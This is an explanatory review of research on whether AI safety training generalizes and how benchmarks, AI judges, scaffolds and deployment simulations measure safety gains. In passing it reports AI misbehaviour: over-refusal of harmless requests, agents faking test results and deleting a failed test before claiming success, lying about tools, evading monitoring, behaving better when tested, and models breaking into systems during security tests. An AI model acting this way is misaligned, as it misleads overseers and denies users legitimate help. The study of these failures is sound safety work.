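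For all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The improvement also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, the researchers chose unseen benchmarks that tested the same underlying failure in a new domain, scenario or format. For deception, both the old and the new benchmarks tested lying under pressure, so the result does not cover lying on instruction, which they consider a different failure.

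They also tried using only one benchmark. The best method for prompt injection removed 70.9% of failures on the benchmark used to choose it. It removed 2.0% of failures on a second benchmark and increased them by 11.9% on a third. In a larger experiment, three teams of agents each worked on a single benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Each winning method changed the average score by no more than 3 points on the benchmarks its team had not used.

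Part of the problem was that models could score well on the benchmarks by refusing requests. The researchers rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, the rejected methods removed 80.1% of failures, while the accepted methods removed 28.6%. On another, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Some rejected methods left models answering as few as 6% of harmless requests, well below the 58% the researchers required. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have seen the larger safety gains but not this loss of usefulness.

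Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods with better benchmark scores did better in an open-ended audit. In the audit, another AI invents scenarios and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower scores are safer. The table shows four methods for each of two problems. All of these methods improved on every benchmark that the agents had optimized.

| Rank among the agents' methods | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
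|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The bottom-ranked deception method did worse on the audit than no training, despite improving on every benchmark. Audit scores hardly differed between the middle and the top of the ranking. Four methods for each problem are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that a large benchmark gain better predicts whether a method will help elsewhere than which of two good methods is safer.

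### Shared representations and surface cues

Developers would find these results more useful if they could predict which gains will carry over. An explanation of why training generalizes also implies which features of a prompt change how much of a gain carries over.

If safety training changes a representation that many prompts share, the gain should carry over to any prompt that activates it, whatever the wording or language, but should be smaller in languages the model represents poorly. The toxicity experiment fits both predictions. Separately, Yang and colleagues found that a direction in the models' internal activity controlled how safe their search queries were, and that training the models to search had shifted them towards the harmful end. Penalizing this shift during training restored the original safety without reducing their accuracy.

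Refusals transferred poorly to Chinese, which is evidence against this explanation as a general account, since a model can represent Chinese well and still not apply what it learned about refusing in English. The detector that Edman and colleagues trained on English even became worse at classifying posts in other languages. In the toxicity experiment, a correlation of 0.73 accounts for only about half of the variation between languages. The languages with the smallest gains also had the least training text, so some other effect of scarce data could be responsible. Li, Yong and Bach examined the mechanism mainly in one small model.

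A model may instead learn a surface cue, such as a phrase or format that happened to mark unsafe prompts in the training data. The safety gain should then disappear on harmful prompts that lack the cue, and the model should start refusing harmless prompts that contain it. This would explain why methods chosen on a single benchmark failed on others, and why Llama 3.1 became too cautious about harmless questions.

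Surface cues can't easily explain the broadest gains. Training on English reduced toxicity in Chinese as well, although the two languages share neither words nor script. An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues is even harder to explain this way. They first trained one model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. They then trained both models on identical chats expressing those preferences. The first model went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. Since the chats were identical, no cue in them can account for the difference.

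### Graders and variety in training

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so a model may learn to get high scores from that grader without becoming safer in other settings. If so, the safety gain should be largest under the same grader, and smaller under a grader that scores responses differently or when nothing suggests that anyone is grading. Similarly, the models that cheated on coding tasks learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. Choosing a training method by its score creates a similar pressure even without reinforcement learning, as the excessive refusals showed.

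Some of the gains came from training without a grader. Training on documents about Claude's constitution did not reward any behaviour, and the English toxicity training used a fixed set of examples. Several of the gains Chen and colleagues measured also held under different scoring methods, including the audit. Even when gains hold under a new grader, the model may still recognize tests in general and behave better in them. OpenAI lists this as a question for future work on training with documents like those about Claude's constitution.

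If the problem is too little variety in the training data, the gain should be limited to the kinds of prompts the data covers, and adding new kinds should help more than adding similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat-based safety training, while keeping the users' requests the same. Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour in the agentic scenarios improved slightly faster, a statistically significant difference. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also suggested that updated training environments explained why its newer models showed less of the biased reasoning involved. It admitted that its audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe.

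Variety in the training data does not fully explain why safety training carries over, because 3 million tokens of advice on one kind of problem worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. OpenAI's documents included news articles, fiction, lectures and textbook chapters, but had no clear effect on agentic tasks. The explanation is useful only if it specifies what needs to vary, since a thousand chats on different topics may all lack tool use.

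*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough to make models safe on new ones. In its experiments, models learned to imitate a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over less well to new tasks. The paper attributes this to the complicated way that safe behaviour depends on the task. For example, deleting a file may be the purpose of one task but a serious mistake in another.

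*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that safe behaviour carried over to new tasks and scenarios, and to changes in wording and in the agent's permissions. Its tasks set requirements on how an agent could do the work, and breaking them could increase the reward. Perhaps the safe behaviour transferred because the model could read the requirements in each task's context instead of having to infer them. The tendency to break the requirements for a higher reward also carried over to new tasks, so training that generalizes well can spread unsafe behaviour. A developer can check for both by leaving entire kinds of task out of the training, then comparing the model before and after training on those tasks and on harmless requests from them.

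## How scoring and question format affect the measured gain

The experiments on safety training used very different scorers. Perspective API rated text in 17 languages, an AI judge scored audited conversations from 1 to 10, and some tests only checked which multiple-choice answer a model picked. A model that improves on one benchmark but not another may have behaved the same way on both, because the scorers measured different things. Egami and Hartman treat this as the outcome dimension of external validity. The toxicity datasets had the same problem because their annotators used different definitions.

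### One set of responses, two gains

Suppose a developer sends 100 harmful requests to each model. A response may be a refusal, a vague answer with nothing usable in it, or a detailed answer that would help someone cause harm. A strict scorer labels both kinds of answer unsafe, while a lenient scorer labels only the detailed ones unsafe.

| Model | Refusals | Vague answers | Detailed answers | Unsafe rate, strict scorer | Unsafe rate, lenient scorer |
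|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| New model | 85 | 5 | 10 | 15% | 10% |
| Alternative fix | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The new model gains 35 points under the strict scorer and none under the lenient one. The alternative fix gains nothing under the strict scorer and 10 points under the lenient one. Both results are correct because the scorers measure different things. A developer worried about usable help with a weapon needs the lenient scorer, while a company that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss weapons at all needs the strict one. A developer who records all three kinds of response can calculate both gains.

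Scorers can also disagree when they follow the same written rules. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models on 300 medical questions each, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to list missing evidence and avoid a firm diagnosis when the evidence was insufficient. A response counted as unsafe if it gave a firm diagnosis or treatment plan on insufficient information. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the new instructions lowered the unsafe rate from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of about 25 points. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same responses by the same rubric, the drop was 13.1 points.

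Three physicians then reviewed samples of the responses. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged every response they considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. If it had made false alarms that often throughout, the share of responses it flagged could not have fallen below 45%, as it did. So either false alarms were much rarer under the new instructions, which would exaggerate the gain, or the physicians' samples were not typical. On cases with enough information, the new instructions also reduced correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%, a drop not included in the safety score.

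Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that changing only the wording of the judge's instructions moved the harmful rate on the HarmBench benchmark by up to 24.2 points. Varying the judge model as well raised the maximum change to 25.0 points. Both figures are changes in the harmful rate, so they don't directly measure how much a safety gain would change.

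### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

When two benchmarks disagree, either the prompts or the scorers could be responsible. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two by taking the prompts and scorers from five benchmarks and using every scorer on the responses to every prompt set. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI providers' usage policies. The table shows how each scorer rated responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

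| Scorer from | What counts as unsafe | Average unsafe score |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some level of answer | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | Not refusing, and being specific and convincing (scored from 0 to 1) | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | Scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 for complying against policy | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Containing specific harmful details | 0.12 |

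The 13 open models were four general chat models, three "abliterated" models (altered to stop them refusing), and six other fine-tuned models, some of them for medicine or finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated that answer, so random variation in the answers can't explain the differences between scorers.

For each model, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much the unsafe rate varied when they changed only the scorer and when they changed only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for changing scorers and 0.099 for changing prompts. Scorers caused more variation than prompts for 8 of the 13 models. A one-sided test gave p = 0.05 (about 0.10 two-sided), and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. The difference was largest for the abliterated and specialized models.

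Scores on HarmEval's prompts depended most on the choice of scorer, with an average standard deviation of 0.197, compared with about 0.107 for prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. HarmEval's prompts were selected because an automatic classifier rated them as highly toxic, which favors offensive wording. Those in the other two benchmarks were selected for having a specific answer or a clearly achievable harmful result. A developer can therefore make a measured gain depend less on the scorer by choosing prompts where it is clear what a harmful answer would contain.

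Rankings are better evidence than rates of whether gains are stable, because a scorer that raises every model's rate equally leaves the rankings unchanged. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked between 11 and 13, and two of the abliterated models always ranked between 1 and 4. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 moved much more, and one finance model moved across nine positions.

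A change as drastic as removing a model's refusals therefore shows up under almost any scorer, but a modest gain between two fairly safe models may show up under only some. The study compares different models, though. Two versions of one model may give more similar responses, so different scorers may rank them in the same order more often.

### Agreement about the same kind of harm

Benchmarks could agree on an overall ranking but disagree about a particular harm, such as privacy violations. To check for this, Khan and Hadfield-Menell used the multitrait-multimethod comparison, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Suppose psychologists measure people's anxiety and sociability, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by friends. If the questionnaire measures anxiety, its anxiety scores should agree more closely with the friends' ratings of anxiety than with its sociability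 scores. If they don't, the scores may depend more on the method than on the trait.

Here the kinds of harm are the traits and the benchmarks are the methods. The convergent correlation is how similarly different benchmarks rank the models on the same harm, and the discriminant correlation is how similarly one benchmark ranks them on that harm and on others. The comparison supports a benchmark's category if the convergent correlation is higher.

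| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm pass, out of ten categories. The last three pass by less than 0.01, which means little with 13 models. The test is also hard to pass if models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others, because every correlation is then high. Privacy, political campaigning and hate fail badly, which is a clearer result. In these categories, a model's rank depends more on which benchmark tested it than on the category of harm.

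Scorers disagree partly because they penalize different things. When a user asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, some scorers penalize any substantial explanation, while others penalize only step-by-step instructions. Models often refuse questions about race or politics but add an explanation, which a scorer with a broad rule about "ethical concern" may penalize. The benchmarks may also use the same category name for different kinds of requests. A drop in privacy violations on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a drop on another, while a gain on fraud is more likely to show up on both.

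### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, but users rarely give a model a list of answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The questions tested sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions), truthfulness about common misconceptions, and social bias, with general knowledge for comparison. A fifth set of only ten questions, about AI itself, showed almost no difference between the two formats. Higher scores are better here.

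| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The scorer changed along with the format. Software read the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, and an AI judge assessed the open-ended answers. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the differences of about 5 to 20 points, if any, came from the models' behaviour and how much from the scoring.

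The difference between formats also varied by model, so format affects comparisons between models as well as their scores. On the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57.1% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 42.1%. On the open-ended versions, the figures were 60.0% and 75.0%. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Opus would look like a loss of 15 points in one format and a gain of 15 in the other. With only 70 questions, both figures are imprecise. Gringras suggests that the formats may give different results because a multiple-choice question displays the flattering answer, whereas in the open-ended version a model has to come up with it.

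Simple scoring software can be unreliable too. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by looking for keywords. Gringras later replaced this with an AI judge and found that keyword matching would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. On one measure, the switch turned a 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek V3.2 into a 3.6-point rise. In a side experiment, the software counted the pronoun "I" as an answer option. Fixing this error reduced the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15.

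### Answer options lost inside a scaffold

A scaffold is software built around a model to divide up its work, give it tools or add checks. In the main part of the study, Gringras tested six models with and without three scaffolds, collecting 60,112 scored responses. The four benchmarks covered sycophancy, misconceptions, social bias, and whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The first scaffold, ReAct, let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second had a copy of the model criticize its draft answer. The third, map-reduce, had the model split a question into smaller ones, answer each separately and combine the results.

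The first two scaffolds each lowered the overall share of safe responses by 0.8 points. Map-reduce, which splits up a task, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), from 75.9% to 68.6%. Missing answer options may explain this larger fall, because most of the questions were multiple choice and the splitting step usually dropped the options. Gringras traced 150 questions through that step. Half of them contained answer options at the start, but only 8 of the 423 smaller questions they were split into did. The model saw the options again only when it combined the results.

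Gringras then put the answer options back for 200 of the questions about misconceptions and social bias. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost score for four models and none of it for a fifth, Meta's Llama 4. The restored version also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may explain part of the recovery. Even so, much of the drop on these questions seems to come from the missing options rather than from the models becoming less truthful or more biased. Open-ended questions from users don't come with answer options, so the 7.3-point figure would be a poor forecast for those users.

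The map-reduce scaffold hardly changed the average score of five models on the same 500 sycophancy questions, but it moved individual models' scores in opposite directions. Opus's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Someone replacing Llama 4 with Opus would measure a gain of 38 points without the scaffold and 2.4 points with it.

Gringras looked for a reason in the smaller questions the models wrote. About half of Opus's sets of questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus resisted the user's view 19% of the time with those sets and 46% of the time with its other sets. Only a quarter of Llama 4's sets mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. This is an association found after the fact, so it doesn't establish the cause.

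### How reliable one overall safety score is

If a developer averages a model's results over several benchmarks and scaffolds, would a different selection give similar differences between models? Psychologists answer such questions with a generalizability coefficient:

G = variance from stable differences between models / (that variance + variance from the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds).

The second variance in the denominator includes only effects that change the differences between models. A coefficient of 1 means another selection would reproduce those differences, and 0 means the average contains no information about them.

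Gringras estimated G at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation includes only five models. The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.00 if the calculation includes responses that the study excluded as faulty. Gringras would expect about 0.51 with twice as many scaffolds and three times as many benchmarks. The result doesn't justify relying on an overall safety score when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't show that such a score is unreliable either.

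The study also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. For a safety gain, that comparison matters less than whether the differences between models change from one benchmark to another, because a harder benchmark lowers both models' scores. Such changes explain 1.9% of the variation, slightly more than the 1.5% explained by stable differences between models.

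### A judge calibrated on another model's responses

Landesberg and Narayan used one system's responses to learn a conversion from a judge's scores to more trustworthy verdicts. The conversion failed for a deliberately unhelpful system that answered the same prompts. A developer who learns a conversion from the old model's responses and applies it to the new model's risks the same error. We write f(S) for the verdict that the conversion predicts when the judge's score is S.

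If a judge favours long responses and the new model writes longer ones, the same score corresponds to a worse verdict than it did for the old model. A conversion from scores to verdicts learned from the old model therefore overrates the new one.

To test for such a bias, a developer draws a random sample of the new model's responses and obtains a verdict Y on each. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200. The developer then calculates the mean residual,

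average of Y − f(S).

If it differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the converted scores are biased for that model.

The error in a gain is the difference between the two models' mean residuals. A conversion learned from the old model has a mean residual near zero on that model by design, so any bias on the new model shifts the measured gain by about the same amount. A small sample may not reveal this bias. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 100 verdicts give a standard error of 3 points, and the test could easily miss a bias of 5 points. A bias of that size could account for all of a 5-point gain, though it would hardly matter for a gain of 40 points.

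A judge may also score its own responses differently. When GPT-4o-mini judged code it had written, Landesberg and Narayan found a mean residual of −0.065, so the converted scores were too high. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it judged itself, but near the bottom when other providers' models judged it. A developer who uses the new model to judge both versions risks the same bias.

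### Comparing an old model with a new one

Keeping the same judge for both models seems to make the comparison fair. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, sets out when it does. Write p for a model's true unsafe rate, s for the share of its unsafe responses that the judge flags, and f for the share of its safe responses that the judge flags by mistake. The judged unsafe rate is

f + (s − f) × p.

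If s and f are the same for both models, the measured gain is (s − f) times the true gain, so it is too small but has the right sign. With s = 90% and f = 10%, the running example's gain of 15.2 points would be measured as 12.2 points.

Now suppose that the new model explains its refusals at length, and that the judge mistakes 25% of its safe responses for unsafe ones. The judged unsafe rate is 29.2% for the old model and 30.7% for the new one. The new model therefore appears 1.5 points worse, even though its true unsafe rate is 15.2 points lower.

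Correcting both results with the old model's error rates slightly increases the apparent loss, to 1.9 points. The correction subtracts 10 percentage points and divides by 0.8, which gives the right answer for the old model, 24%, but 25.9% for the new one. The loss grows because the division also enlarges the uncorrected error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a shared calibration set is justified only if the judge has the same error rates on each model, and that moderate differences in those rates distort comparisons more than they distort a single model's result.

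Li tested three judges on software agents, whose work can be checked by running the code. Each judge compared 20 pairs of agent configurations, most of them an older and a newer version, on 250 tasks. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two configurations. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an improvement that the code tests could not establish. Calibrating on the older version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, partly because calibration also amplifies sampling noise.

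These results are about judging whether code works, not whether responses are safe. The judges accepted failed work more often when it came from more capable agents. If judges also missed more of a stronger model's unsafe responses, its safety gain would look too large.

Some developers monitor a judge by having it rescore a fixed set of labelled responses. This can reveal changes in the judge, but not whether it makes different errors on the new model, because the set contains none of that model's responses. Li recommends labelling current responses from both versions of the model to the same tasks. Combining the judge's scores with 80 such labelled tasks narrowed the interval around the difference between versions by only 5%, so a developer who wants a precise measure of the gain needs more labels.

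## Benchmark forecasts compared with deployed models

Researchers usually check a benchmark result against another benchmark, because only the developer can see how a model behaves once people are using it. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave and then measured how often they did in real use.

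### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, starts from conversations that users have had with the current model. The researchers pick a user's message at random and cut the conversation off after it. The new model writes the next reply. An AI grader with fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour checks the reply, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

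The old conversations serve as a random sample of the target's inputs, so the forecast needs no weights. It will be right if the mix of conversations stays the same after the release and the simulated model runs under the same conditions as the real one. Each simulation stops after one reply, which leaves out users' reactions to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model, so the new model continues a conversation that might have gone differently if it had written those replies itself.

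The study covers four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all "Thinking" models, which reason in text before they reply. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

All the ChatGPT conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. The forecasts were therefore tested mainly on ordinary consumer chats, which differ from business uses that have their own instructions and tools.

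### Predicting the direction of a change

OpenAI already had a safety evaluation called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. It covers nine of the categories, and OpenAI replaced its model three times, which gives 27 comparisons between an older and a newer model. For each comparison, Williams and colleagues checked whether the evaluation and the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall in the deployment rate, which gives the sign of the safety gain in that category.

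The deployment rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the comparisons. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where it predicted no change because no model had given an unsafe response. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Many of those small changes may be noise, since a rate of 5.5 per 100,000 is only about 11 cases in a sample of 200,000 conversations.

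The table shows some of the comparisons. The last two columns give rates per 100,000 replies.

| Models and category | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Simulated rate | Deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to 5.1, help with violent crime | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | 12.6 → 9.9 | 9.4 → 7.2 |
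| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, other sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, help with non-violent crime | 7.7% → 0.0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |

Challenging Prompts predicted the size of gains poorly. The unsafe rate for sexual content involving minors fell by nine tenths on the evaluation but by about a quarter in deployment. A benchmark built from earlier models' failures tends to exaggerate gains and contains far more difficult requests than ordinary traffic. For other sexual content, both methods predicted a fall in the unsafe rate, but the rate in deployment rose by two thirds.

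Predicted falls in the unsafe rate matter most to a developer who relies on a measured improvement. The rate on Challenging Prompts fell in 10 of the 27 comparisons, and the deployment rate fell in 7 of those. The simulation predicted 16 falls, and 11 of them happened, so the two methods were about equally reliable when they predicted an improvement. The simulation was more accurate overall because it predicted increases better, getting 9 of 11 right compared with 9 of 14 for Challenging Prompts. These are small numbers from one company's models, and several of the changes were tiny.

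The change in deployment reflects any change in what users asked for as well as any safety gain, because the rates for the older and newer models come from different months. OpenAI could have avoided this by randomly assigning users to the models during the same weeks.

### Predicting the rate

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tested whether the simulation could predict the rates themselves. They compared it with the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2. To score a forecast p against a realized rate q, they used the negative log-likelihood,

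−(q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)),

which is lowest when p equals q. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the statistical test gave no support to the hypothesis that it was the better forecast (p = 0.66).

A few common kinds of misbehaviour largely determined that average. All the rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | "No change" forecast | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's realized rate |
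|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also wrongly predicted a large fall in invented facts, which hurt its average score more than the correct prediction helped. Without the invented-facts category, its average score would have beaten a forecast of "no change", so 20 categories are too few to decide which forecast is better in general. The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate.

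The simulation did better in categories where GPT-5.4 differed more from GPT-5.2. Its forecast was closer than a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This split favors the simulation because it selects categories where "no change" is known to have been wrong, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

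Across 60 category-release pairs, the forecast and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the realized rate. The high correlation is limited evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others under every model, and so even last year's rates would correlate strongly with this year's.

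Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, which protects against adjusting a forecast to fit the outcome. They improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After looking, they corrected two mistakes. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look worse than it was, and another error had weakened the rate forecasts from Challenging Prompts. After the corrections, the simulation still beat those forecasts in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8, but the researchers say this final comparison should not count as confirmatory.

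### Errors from the simulated environment

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations changed or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the real model ran. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after the release. The total error is then a product:

realized rate / forecast = (realized rate / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / simulated rate on old conversations).

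The ratio in the first brackets compares the same model on the same mix of conversations, so any difference comes from the environment. In the other ratio, only the conversations change.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. The change in conversations can explain at most a factor of 2.5 of that, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Reweighting the old conversations to match the new ones would have left most of this error. Errors from the environment and from the change in conversations can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the environment was realistic.

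An error in the environment affects a predicted direction less than a predicted rate, provided it affects both models alike. The simulation underestimated the rate of harassment for both GPT-5.2 (37.6 per 100,000, when the real rate was 56.0) and GPT-5.4 (36.5, when the real rate was 63.4). It would still have predicted the direction correctly if it had underestimated both rates by the same proportion. Because it underestimated the rate for GPT-5.4 by more, it predicted a slight fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, when the rate actually rose.

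Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference. Tool use is a more lasting problem because an agent's next step may depend on the files in a repository or the state of a website, which the developer often can't reconstruct. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast.

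They had another language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour were also similar in simulated and real sessions. This needed a separate check because a session can look real and still produce the wrong rate.

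Deployment simulation usually misses very rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The simulation can reveal new kinds of failure, because an automated audit searches the simulated replies for misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. The researchers know of no other new kind of misbehaviour in this traffic, so the test is limited evidence of how much the audit would catch.

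### Public conversations in place of private logs

Because outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection, whose users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Over three releases, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The old conversations therefore give some information about which model is safer, but a developer who relied on them to choose between two similar models would often choose wrongly.

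*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. For the misalignment categories, such as invented facts and false claims about finished work, the average forecast was off by a factor of 3.6. The factor rose to 4.0 when the grader could not read the model's reasoning, which companies usually keep from outsiders. Most forecasts were of the right order of magnitude, and 95% were within a factor of about 11.

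Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools, as in the other categories. Six of the eight misalignment categories are agentic, so this figure and the 3.6-fold average can't be the same kind of average, and a few very large errors probably account for the larger one. The forecasts were worse for agentic categories because WildChat has almost no long tasks with tools, and reweighting its conversations can't add them. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two messages from the user, and 3% are just a single greeting.

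Newer public collections could fill part of the gap. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public SWE-chat dataset. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Replaying such sessions with a new model would still require simulating the agent's tools.

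### Agreement with Petri's rankings

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 of the prompts, and GPT-5.4 labelled each answer by whether it contained any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial multi-turn conversations that try to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight. For the 11 models in both rankings, the correlation was 0.973, and the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

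The agreement between the WildChat and Petri rankings is surprising because WildChat consists largely of short, ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. A model's behaviour in ordinary chats may reflect a broad tendency that also governs its behaviour when the stakes are high, in which case a gain on ordinary prompts would be some evidence of a gain on dangerous ones. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend heavily on ordinary failures, such as made-up facts or poor judgement about when to refuse. Both methods would then measure the same everyday quality, and their agreement would provide little evidence about high-stakes behaviour. One way to find out would be to rank the models using only Petri's most serious failures and compare that ranking with WildChat's.

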